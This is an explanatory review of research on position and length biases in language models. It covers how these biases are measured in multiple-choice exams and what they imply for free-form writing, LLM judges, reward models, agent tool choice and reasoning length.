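# Do the position and length biases that language models show in multiple-choice tests also appear in free-form writing and agent tasks?

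## What are position bias and length bias, and what could they mean outside multiple choice?

Position bias is a change in a language model's choice or accuracy that comes only from where something appears, not from its content. Length bias is a preference for longer or shorter text that the content does not justify. In a multiple-choice test, a model's answer can depend on an option's place in the list or the number of words in it. Outside tests, people use language models to write free-form answers, to judge other texts, and as agents, which take several actions, such as searching the web or calling a software tool, and see the results before they finish.

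Suppose a test question is "What is the capital of France?" and the options are Paris, Berlin, Madrid and Rome. These options have 24 possible orders, but four are enough to put each option in each position once.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Paris | Berlin | Madrid | Rome |
| Order 2 | Rome | Paris | Berlin | Madrid |
| Order 3 | Madrid | Rome | Paris | Berlin |
| Order 4 | Berlin | Madrid | Rome | Paris |

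An unbiased model that correctly identifies the capital picks Paris each time, so its letter moves from A to D. An unbiased model can still be wrong: if it mistakes Rome for the capital, it picks Rome each time and scores zero. A model that always replies "A" is right only in order 1, and its 25% average looks like guessing unless you compare the orders. These orders are counterbalanced, which means that each candidate appears equally often in each position.

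### Permutation invariance and the position effect

A permutation is a reordering, and a model is permutation-invariant if reordering the options leaves its behaviour unchanged. How strict this is depends on what has to stay the same. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, study models that pick one option from a list in a single step. Their strictest definition concerns probabilities: for a question x, every option a and any two orders π and π′,

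p(a | x, π) = p(a | x, π′).

They then use a weaker condition, that the selected answer stays the same across orders. A model that gives Paris a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in another violates the equation but still selects Paris both times. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a still weaker condition, that accuracy over a whole set of questions stays about the same.

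Their measure follows from that condition. Li and colleagues put the correct answer at A for every question and run the test, then repeat the run with the correct answer at B, C and D. The position effect is the gap between the best and the worst run:

Δ = max Acc(k) − min Acc(k),

where Acc(k) is the accuracy with the correct answer in position k. Take 100 questions and a model that gets 84, 76, 75 and 77 of them right in the four runs. Its average is 78% and its position effect is 84 − 75 = 9 points. (In the English tests that Li and colleagues ran, the figure went from 1.0 to 56.9 points, depending on the model and the prompt, the text that the model receives.)

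A position effect of nine points can involve more than nine questions. The model in the example made 16, 24, 25 and 23 errors across the four orders. If these errors overlap as much as possible, the model missed 25 questions at least once and answered the other 75 correctly in every order. If it missed no question twice, it missed 88 questions once and answered only 12 correctly in every order. The position effect is nine points in both cases. Liu and colleagues therefore also report worst-case accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every order, and a flip rate, the share of pairs of orders that produce different answers. A model that picks Paris in three orders and Berlin in the fourth has a flip rate of one half, since three of the six possible pairs have different answers.

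Some flips have nothing to do with order. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce two different answers. The rate at which this happens is called the noise floor, and it can be high. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), a study of which web pages a model cites, found that 15% of yes-or-no citation decisions changed on a rerun of the identical input. The position effect is the largest figure minus the smallest, so it can never be negative, and noise alone pushes it up.

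Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, which many tasks lack. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that some errors can be detected without one. Swapping the order of two summaries cannot change which is better, so a judge whose verdict changes is wrong in at least one order. The error matters less when the summaries are close in quality, and not at all if they are equally good and the judge had to pick one.

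*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) makes that distinction precise. It names three directions of bias: primacy (favoring the first option), recency (the last) and centrality (the middle of three). It then asks whether order only breaks ties or overrides a real preference. In its illustration, a model values option a at 5 and option b at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, a setting that removes nearly all randomness, the model always picks the first option, just as it would if it valued them equally. If random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's value, a wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and b wins 87.5% of the time when it does. The difference reveals a preference for b that the choices at temperature 0 did not show.

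Yin and colleagues call such a preference fragile, and they call a preference robust if it holds in both orders. They asked three small models from 2024 to choose wall colours for a child's room, with the colours grouped into four levels of quality. At temperature 0, the results looked like indifference for every combination of model and quality level. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve combinations showed a statistically significant preference. So at least some order effects lead a model to choose the option it prefers less, which tie-breaking does not explain.

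### Three meanings of position

So far, "position" has meant candidate position, which is the place of a possible answer among the alternatives the model sees, such as exam options, summaries, tools or products. The term also has two other meanings, neither of which requires a list of alternatives.

Evidence position is where the information or task that the model needs appears in the prompt. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed school maths problems without answer options either at the end or in the middle of a long prompt, with other solved problems around them. At about 64,000 tokens, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of the same problems in the middle, though several other models' accuracy hardly changed. Evidence position should be measured separately from candidate position, because Li and colleagues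 found that the two affected the same models differently. On exam questions with options, accuracy was generally highest when the correct option came first. When the answer was in one of 20 documents, accuracy was generally higher with that document at the beginning or end than in the middle.

Output position is where an idea, number or answer appears in the text a model writes. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where they put the correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro favoured B and C, Llama 3.1 8B favoured A, and nearly every model underused D. When the researchers removed the letters, the correct answers shifted towards first place. Shuffling the options can't test for this bias, because the order doesn't exist until the model has written it. Tang and colleagues instead compared how often the correct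 answer appeared in each place with the 25% expected from an even spread.

### Four meanings of length

Option-length bias is a preference for longer or shorter answer options that their content does not justify. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, illustrate it with a question about the capital of France, adding an irrelevant remark about art, fashion and food to the option Paris, or one about culture and landmarks to Berlin. Lengthening the correct option raised accuracy for all seven models they tested, and lengthening a wrong option lowered it for all seven. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text, attributes the bias to models treating a long option as a sign of confidence, which often outweighs the picture when the options are hard to tell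 apart.

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer or shorter written responses of equal quality. Equal quality is hard to establish because a longer response often contains more. When the judges in the study by Zarei and colleagues compared summaries of uncontrolled length, they chose the longer one in 74% of the decided comparisons, but that figure alone does not show a bias. When all summaries were held to a length budget, the judges still chose the slightly longer one in 57%.

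*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) more directly separates a preference for length from a preference for completeness. Some pairs set an answer against a padded version almost three times as long, where a fair judge should declare a tie. Others set a complete answer against a truncated one, and there all five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. On the padded pairs, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models favoured the padded version, but GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter text, so a judge can evidently prefer complete answers without preferring longer ones.

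Length bias also matters in training, where developers use a reward model to score another model's responses and train that model to earn high scores. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) paired a wrong answer with a concise correct answer and then with a wordy correct one, so that length varied while correctness stayed fixed. An older reward model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Training on such scores could pass the bias on, but the study did not test whether it does.

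The remaining two meanings are conditions under which a model works, not preferences. Reasoning length is the number of tokens a model writes while reasoning before it answers. A user can ask a model to reason first with a phrase like "let's think step by step", a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning models reason this way by default. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varies their reasoning budget, with ceilings from 0 to 8,192 tokens, and also counts the tokens they used.

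Whole-input length is the size of the entire prompt. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), performance on maths, question answering and coding fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. This effect is easy to confuse with an effect of evidence position, because text inserted after a passage both lengthens the prompt and moves the passage further from the end. Zhang and colleagues varied input length and evidence position separately.

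### When using order is reasonable

Search engines put the pages they rate most relevant at the top, so a result's position is evidence of its relevance. Someone who trusts the first result more than the fifth is using that evidence, and a model that does so may be too, unless the list has been shuffled.

A large gap in citation rates between search ranks is weak evidence of position bias. Selvam and Ghosh had GPT-5.4 answer everyday questions using web search. The model cited 85.1% of the pages that it first saw at rank 1 and 42.8% of those at rank 5. The researchers then froze the search records, swapped two pages that supported the same fact, and had the model write its answer again. Being in the higher position raised a page's citation rate by 7.9 points in the main experiment and by 0.0 points in a separate check. These comparisons cover different sets of pages, so subtracting the effect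 of the swap from the original gap doesn't give the effect of page quality.

Order can also carry information about time. A recommender system that reads a customer's history should take into account which items are recent. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) describes a test on video games in which randomly shuffling that history barely changed the average quality of a language model's recommendations. The model was still sensitive to order, since its results varied much more than those of older recommender systems. But it did not use time reliably, since the true chronological order did not always give the best recommendations.

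Position bias is harder to interpret when a researcher shuffles search results and the model cannot tell. A model that receives a list from a search tool has some reason to expect the best match at the top, but it has no such reason with options A to D in an exam. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, point out that coming first does not make a document more reliable, which is true in their experiment because they set the order themselves. Both cases meet the definition of position bias, since only the position changed. However, an order effect in a search task is weaker evidence of a defect in the model than an equal effect in an exam. Whether or not the model is defective, the effect puts a good page at the bottom of the list at a disadvantage.

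### What the question becomes in each format

If a prompt asks for the capital of France without listing options, the model cannot favour option A. The bias disappears because the format has changed, which doesn't show that the model is more robust. We therefore have to ask a different question for each format to find out whether the bias carries over.

| What varies | In free-form writing | In an agent task |
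|---|---|---|
| Candidate position | No counterpart without candidates | Does the agent pick a tool, product or page for its place in a list? |
| Evidence position | Does the answer change when a document or the task moves within the prompt? | Does the order of search results or tool outputs change the final answer? |
| Output position | Do certain ideas or numbers land in a regular place in the text? | Do certain items land first in the agent's plans or reports? |
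| Option length | No counterpart without options | Does a longer description win a tool or product more choices? |
| Response length | Does the model write more than the task needs, and do judges reward it? | Does the agent give more weight to a longer page or report? |
| Reasoning length | Does more reasoning make the answer less sensitive to order? | Does more reasoning before each action do so? |
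| Whole-input length | Does quality fall as the prompt grows? | Does quality fall as the record of past actions grows? |

Fein and colleagues use "free-form" for a test that lists the options in running text, separated by commas and without letters. Removing the letters changes the task less than removing the options would, because the model still sees the options in an order and their position can still affect its answer.

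Agent tasks can also combine rows of the table. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, an agent searches a small set of documents, sees a page of short extracts, decides which documents to open and then answers. Each result is a candidate for opening and, once the agent reads it, evidence for the answer. Xiao and Yu swapped the positions of a document that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer. A wrong answer might mean that the agent never opened the better document, or that it opened it but followed the other one anyway. Xiao and Yu recorded which documents the agent opened as well as its answers, and found that both happened. When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer only when it hadn't opened the correct document, while MiniMax M2.5 often did so after opening it.

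## How large are position effects in multiple-choice tests, and what causes them?

In 2023, moving the correct answer from one letter to another could change a model's accuracy by 30 points. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested models on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, with every correct answer moved to the same letter. Llama 30B, an open model from Meta, scored 68.2% when the correct answers were at A and 41.2% when they were at D. Falcon 40B Instruct did the opposite, scoring 38.3% at A and 69.1% at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best at C, where it scored 13.3 points higher than at its worst letter.

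Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reported gaps of about 13 to 75 points, but they calculated them differently, using the answer key to find the best and worst order for each question separately. The model in the earlier example has a position effect of nine points, but if it never missed the same question twice, it would score 100% with the best orders and 12% with the worst, a gap of 88 points. The smallest gap they found was 13.1 points, for GPT-4 on logic puzzles of which it normally solved 92.3%.

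### Newer models and other languages

Li and colleagues repeated the fixed-letter test on eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). They used all of MMLU and set the temperature to 0. They asked the models either to answer directly or to think step by step, and gave them either no examples or five solved ones. None of the models used the separate thinking mode that some models offer. That mode nearly removed the effect in DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives the position effect in points.

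| English MMLU | Direct | Direct, 5 examples | Step by step | Step by step, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

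With examples, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Without them, the effect was 15.3 points, so the examples caused most of the drop. Li and colleagues suspect that the correct answers in the examples were unevenly spread across the letters. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2 also became more biased with examples, while the other five models became slightly less biased.

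Answering step by step usually reduced the position effect. Without examples in the prompt, the effect fell for six of the eight models, stayed the same for GPT-5.2 and rose for DeepSeek-V3.2. With examples, it fell for every model except GPT-5.2, whose effect of 8.1 points was its largest in English.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the table supports this mainly when 1.7-billion-parameter models are compared with larger ones. Qwen3-32B has the lowest average bias over the four settings (3.8 points), below GPT-5.2 (4.4) and DeepSeek-V4 (4.6). Qwen3-235B averages 6.6, more than Qwen3-8B.

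For four other languages they used a parallel version of the exam, with 1,425 questions per language and step-by-step answers without examples.

| Step by step | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
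| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

A model with a small position effect in English can have a large one in another language. GPT-5.2's effect rises from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's from 2.9 to 29.5 in Arabic. Only DeepSeek-V4 stays below four points in every language tested. The smaller samples make small effects less certain. If a model scores 80% and each answer is an independent draw, the best and worst of four runs on 1,425 questions differ by about two points on average by chance. Chance could therefore explain much of DeepSeek-V4's effect in the table, but not GPT-5.2's 20.8 points.

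### Ceiling effects

On English MMLU, with direct answers and no examples, the position effect fell from 13.3 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Some of that fall may be arithmetic, because a model that makes few errors has little room for a position effect. If a model's average accuracy over the four positions is a, the effect is largest when all its errors occur at one position, which gives

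Δ ≤ 4(1 − a).

A model that averages 98% can have a position effect of at most eight points, and one that averages 99% can have an effect of at most four. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) derives the same limit for the share of questions on which a model changes its answer.

Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, found statistically detectable position bias only where a model's accuracy lay between roughly 60% and 95%. Within that range, weaker models' accuracy fell steadily from A to D, while some models in a narrow range of ability had a drop only at D. The study used 24,000 calls to run every possible order of the options for questions from five MMLU subjects on GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Tamba published a cryptographic fingerprint of the study's predictions before seeing half of the data, so that nobody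 could alter them afterwards.

Tamba argues that the best models score above this band on MMLU, so a null result means that the bias is not measurable there, not that it is absent. That is right for a test of this size, which had only 50 questions per subject (24,000 calls across four models, five subjects and 24 orders). But a larger test can detect smaller effects, and the English runs by Li and colleagues had about 14,000 questions per position.

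The accuracy ceiling affects how to interpret a result from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past tests, shuffled the five options of each question once, and compared accuracy before and after. No model's accuracy changed significantly. GPT-5 went from 98.8% to 98.7% and Claude Opus 4 from 97.9% to 98.0%. One small model gained almost 12 percentage points from the shuffle on a separate set of only 77 questions, but lost 0.1 points on the 1,037 questions.

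Two small models scored 57% and 63%, far below the ceiling, and switched between right and wrong on 25% to 30% of the questions. Gains and losses nearly cancelled. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, for example, lost 150 questions and gained 158. Ku takes this balance as a sign that the changes were random and unrelated to position, but position bias can produce the same balance. If a model favours A, and the correct answers are evenly spread over the letters both before and after the shuffle, the model gains the questions whose correct option moves to A and loses about as many whose correct option moves away from A.

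Ku's other measurements are better evidence against a strong bias. No model's choice of letters differed significantly from an even spread. When Ku ran the same questions five times, the small models gave the same answer every time on only 35% and 45% of them, so random variation could account for many of the switches.

Another way to avoid the ceiling is to make the test harder. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 400 questions from Ukraine's exam for judges and showed models the options without the question. Some models can still do well, because the correct option often reads more like real law than the others. Ovcharov then moved the correct option through all four slots. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time with the correct option first and 65.0% with it last. GPT-5.6 was right about half the time in every slot, with 8.5 points between its best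 and worst slots. A score near 100% could have hidden a large position effect, but GPT-5.6 scored low enough for one to show, and none did. The test is artificial, though, and doesn't measure how strongly Sonnet 4.6 favours the last option when it can read the question.

### How often answers change and where they land

The order of options can change individual answers while barely affecting the average. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a social bias test in which the model could answer or abstain. Changing only the order of the options made the model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions, but the overall abstention rate measured with a single fixed order was off by just 0.21 points.

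Ok and colleagues give an exact formula for this relationship. With counterbalanced orders, a model that sticks to one option gives each letter once, so only the questions on which it changes its mind can make the overall spread of letters uneven. The formula is

SD(f) = F × SD(g),

where SD is the standard deviation across letters, f is each letter's share of all answers, F is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes, and g is each letter's share of the answers to those questions.

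For example, two models might both answer A 32.5% of the time and each of the other letters 22.5% of the time. When the options are reordered, the first model still answers A on 10% of the questions and keeps the same option, whatever its letter, on the rest. The second model changes its option on 60% of the questions, with a mild lean towards A. A score based only on how often each letter is chosen is the same for both, although order affects six times as many questions in the second model.

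Ok and colleagues measured both factors in 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, counting the most probable letter as the model's answer. More accurate models changed their answers much less often (rank correlation −0.95). Each model changed its answers mostly on questions where its two leading options had similar probabilities. The letter it changed to depended mainly on its general preference for certain letters.

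This fits a conjecture by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three choices and a preference for certain positions decides between them. Uncertainty determines how many questions this preference can affect, but it can't explain why the preference is for A in one model and D in another.

The two factors also respond to different remedies. On benchmarks with at least three options, the average position effect was 16.7 points. PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues that divides out each model's estimated preference for each letter, reduced it to 9.6 points but barely affected the share of answers that changed with option order. Combining the probabilities from an order and its reverse reduced the position effect to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the changes. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions that the models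 got wrong in every order rose by 6.2 points, so some of the answers that became stable were wrong.

### A preference for a label or for a slot

A model with a label preference tends to answer with a certain letter, whichever option that letter marks. A model with a slot preference tends to choose the first or last option, whatever its label. In an ordinary exam, A always comes first, so a preference for the letter A produces the same answers as a preference for the first option.

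Zheng and colleagues separated label preference from slot preference in GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one test they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. In another they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. They measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions of the correct answer. On MMLU it was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that label preference was a main cause, and that slot preference was weaker and less regular.

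Removing the letters also changed the task, because the model had to write a whole option instead of one letter. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues read the answer differently, by comparing the probabilities of the option texts. Some models, including Llama 30B and Falcon 40B, still had a clear bias without letters. Llama 2 70B's bias grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks, perhaps because its label and slot preferences had partly cancelled each other.

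Ovcharov reached nearly the opposite conclusion by changing the labels. With the question hidden, Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic and 9.0% with digits. How often it chose the last option varied more, from 31.0% with digits to 47.7% with Cyrillic letters. Ovcharov therefore describes the bias as primarily positional, with the label a secondary influence.

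Zheng and colleagues had also replaced the letters with digits and lower-case letters, found no great change, and counted this as support for label preference. But this kind of result can't separate label preference from position preference, because A, a and 1 each start a familiar series and also come first in the list. Shuffling the labels out of their usual order is a more informative test, but the evidence from it comes from 2023 models. PriDe doesn't separate the two either, because it removes any combined preference a model has for the label "A" and the first position.

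Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested position more directly by having GPT-4 rank the options, then moving only its top two choices and keeping the others in order. Putting these two in the first and last places reproduced 62.9% of the full gap on commonsense questions. Fixing them next to each other and shuffling the rest left 22.7% of the gap. The distance between close competitors therefore matters, which a preference for the letter A alone would not predict. *Order Matters*, Megagon Labs' summary of the work, also mentions similar sensitivity when models sort lists and rank documents, but gives no figures.

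### Causal attention and position encoding

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called causal attention lets a token draw information only from the tokens before it. If the options are Paris, Berlin, Madrid and Rome, the model processes "Paris" without information from the other options, but "Rome" with information from all three before it. The model also needs a position encoding, which marks each token's position in the text. The most common kind, rotary encoding, tends to weaken attention between distant tokens.

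Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that order can affect a transformer's output only through causal attention and position encoding, because every other operation treats a token the same way wherever it appears. They tested this by changing both in trained models. Their method lets the segments of a prompt, such as two answers or 20 documents, attend to each other in both directions. It then replaces the segments' original positions with new ones based on how much attention each one receives. They averaged this attention over each segment's length because summing it had replaced the position bias with a length bias. With these changes, the output is provably the same for every order of the segments.

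In one test, models chose the better of two answers to reasoning problems. Qwen1.5 110B was right 90.0% of the time when the better answer came first and 73.0% when it came second. With the changed attention mechanism, it was right 86.2% of the time in either order. None of the tests used exams with lettered options.

With 20 documents in the prompt, causal attention generally favoured the early ones, while rotary encoding favoured the late ones, which leaves those in the middle at a disadvantage. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) derives a similar U-shaped pattern from causal attention combined with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The predicted pattern closely matched the influence of tokens at different positions in trained models.

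Wang and colleagues' experiment shows how order enters the calculation, but it doesn't explain which position a particular model favours. On their full set of comparisons, Qwen1.5 4B was right 29.5% of the time when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. The 110B model from the same family did better when the better answer came first (87.2% versus 75.7%). Both models have the same causal structure, so something they learned must determine which position they favour.

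### Habits from training data

Zheng and colleagues found no simple support for the idea that a model might prefer C because C was the right answer more often in the exams it saw during training. Llama models of different sizes learned from the same data but showed no consistent pattern of preferences. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the order of the data, the size of the model and the training settings interact. The Llama result weakens the idea that models copy letter frequencies directly, but not the broader idea that they learn their preferences in training. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also leave the role of training data open.

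A direct test would train otherwise identical models on data with different mixes of correct letters, but neither team did this. The closest evidence comes from solved examples in the prompt, which researchers can change without retraining the model. Llama 30B disfavoured C without examples and favoured it after five. The jump from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B is similar evidence, but Li and colleagues did not separate the effect of the letters in the examples from the effect of the examples' other features.

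Their results by language are also hard to explain unless training plays a part. GPT-5.2 has the same architecture in both languages, and the options had the same letters in the same places, but the effect was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese. The model may have learned different habits in the two languages, or it may be less certain of its answers in Chinese and so fall back on the same habit more often.

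### What each cause predicts outside exams

Each cause depends on a different feature of the prompt, so the effect of changing the prompt depends on which feature changes. The predictions below follow from the mechanisms and are not measured results.

| Cause | Options without letters | Long documents | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label preference | The effect disappears | No effect unless the documents carry numbers or letters | No effect unless the results carry labels; if they do, the effect follows the label |
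| Slot preference | The effect stays in the same slot | The same slot wins, however long the documents are | The same slot wins in each list of results |
| Causal attention and position encoding | The effect stays | The effect changes with distance, and the middle may suffer most | The effect also reaches results from separate calls, because they lie at different distances |
| Habits from training | Exam habits weaken, and habits from other kinds of list may replace them | The model favours places where useful text usually stood in training | The model favours top results if it learned from ranked ones |

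As the previous section described, the models that Li and colleagues tested did best in exams when the correct option came first, but when given 20 documents, they did best when the relevant one came first or last. If the models simply preferred one slot, they would have done best with the same position in both tasks. The result fits the architectural explanation better, although a model could also have learned separate habits for exams and documents.

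Researchers could separate a slot preference from an effect of distance by inserting irrelevant text between two search results, which moves them further apart without changing their order. A slot preference would leave the model's choice unchanged, whereas attention and position encoding could change it. To test for a label preference, researchers could number the results and then swap the numbers without moving the text.

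Suppose an agent reads one page after its first search and another after its third. The pages never appear together in a list, so neither a label preference nor a slot preference applies. But the page from the first search is further from the final answer in the agent's record. An order effect would have to come from the architecture or from a learned habit, such as treating later information as more up to date.

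Under all four explanations, the effect should be strongest when the candidates are close in quality. If one tool is plainly right for a task, an agent may choose it wherever it appears in the list, just as a strong model answers an easy exam question correctly whichever letter the right answer has. A test of tool choice therefore needs some closely matched tools, or it will have the same ceiling problem as MMLU.

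## Does longer reasoning strengthen or weaken position bias?

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how longer reasoning affects position bias. Wang's *More Thinking, More Bias* found that position bias in multiple-choice tests rises with the length of a model's reasoning. Li and colleagues found that models with a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, are almost immune to it. But Wang compared questions on which the same model reasoned briefly or at length, whereas Li and colleagues compared a model's results with its thinking mode on and off. Thinking could therefore reduce position bias overall and still leave most of the remaining bias on the questions the model reasons about longest.

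### How both results can be true

In 12 of the 13 configurations that Wang tested, questions with longer reasoning showed more position bias. The partial correlations, which measure how closely reasoning length and position bias vary together after adjusting for other factors, ranged from 0.11 to 0.41. Squaring these values gives the share of the remaining variation that the two have in common, about 1% to 17%, so reasoning length is a weak to moderate predictor of which questions are sensitive to order.

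An average over a whole test can hide this pattern. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, had a position bias score of 0.019 over all questions, but 0.071 in the quarter with the longest reasoning. If the overall score is a plain average over questions, the other three quarters averaged about 0.002, so nearly all of the bias came from the questions with the longest reasoning.

Li and colleagues turned on thinking mode in DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 for both the exam questions and the questions with 20 documents. DeepSeek-V3.2 became less sensitive to position in both tests. On the exam, DeepSeek-V4 was already nearly even across positions without thinking, so it had little room to improve. Its accuracy fell with thinking on, which they tentatively attribute to overthinking simple questions. Their general claim about thinking models therefore rests mostly on DeepSeek-V3.2. They also did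 not sort the questions by reasoning length, so they cannot rule out a bias like the one Wang found in the quarter of questions where DeepSeek-R1 reasoned longest.

A made-up example shows how the two findings can both be true. A model that favours option A answers 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones. In thinking mode, it reasons briefly on the easy questions and at length on the hard ones. The table gives the number of correct answers.

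| | No thinking, correct option at A | No thinking, at B, C or D | Thinking, at A | Thinking, at B, C or D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 easy questions | 855 | 801 | 891 | 891 |
| 100 hard questions | 75 | 35 | 85 | 55 |
| All 1,000 | 930 | 836 | 976 | 946 |

Thinking seems to remove most of the position bias overall, reducing the effect from 9.4 points to 3.0. On the hard questions, the effect falls only from 40 points to 30. Within the thinking-mode results, longer reasoning goes with more bias, but the reasoning did not cause that bias, since the effect on the hard questions was even larger without thinking.

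In this example, only the hard questions fall in the accuracy range where Tamba could detect position bias, with an average accuracy of 62.5% in thinking mode. Accuracy on the easy questions is at or near 100%.

Li and colleagues also looked at why thinking helped in the document test, using 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In 38% of these cases, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had cited documents but left out the most relevant one. The remaining 34% had no visible explanation. A model that goes back and compares the documents plausibly depends less on their order. But the 65 questions are those on which thinking led to more correct answers across the five positions, which does not necessarily mean that it made the model less sensitive to position. A question that the model got wrong in every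 position without thinking and right in every position with it counts as an improvement, even though order made no difference in either case.

### When step-by-step reasoning increases the bias

Reasoning does not reduce position bias in every task. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, each with an expected return and a level of risk. They showed every pair in both orders, which let them separate a preference for a portfolio from a preference for a position.

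The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of choosing A and the probability of choosing B. Suppose a model prefers one portfolio with strength δ and the first position with strength α. The log-odds of choosing A are α + δ when the preferred portfolio comes first and α − δ when it comes second. Averaging the two cancels δ and leaves α. If the portfolios are equally attractive, the model picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^−α). Because A always came first, α combines any preference for the letter A with any preference for the first position.

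Buchanan and Foster estimated α in four small models, once asking for an immediate answer and once asking the models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table also shows each estimate as the chance of picking the first of two equally attractive portfolios.

| | α, immediate answer | Chance of picking the first | α, reasoning first | Chance of picking the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 54% | 2.63 | 93% |
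| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 59% | 1.52 | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 67% | 2.13 | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | 58% | −1.14 | 24% |

Reasoning strengthened the preference for the first portfolio in three models. In Qwen3 8B, it turned a mild preference for the first portfolio into a stronger preference for the second.

Reasoning made the models respond more strongly to the value of the portfolios, but it increased the effect of position even more. In Buchanan and Foster's estimates, a scale factor, κ, converts a difference in value between two portfolios into log-odds. With reasoning, κ rose in all four models, with increases ranging from 4% in Gemma 2 to almost fivefold in Llama. Dividing α by κ gives the weight of position relative to the value of the portfolios. In absolute size, this ratio grew by a factor of 1.6 in Ministral, 1.9 in Qwen3, 2.9 in Gemma 2 and 3.2 in Llama.

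The reversal in Qwen3 8B is less reliable than the other three results because, even without reasoning, the direction of the model's bias depended on which portfolios it was given. When Buchanan and Foster repeated the test without reasoning on ten random samples of portfolio pairs, its average α was −0.99, compared with 0.30 in the first test.

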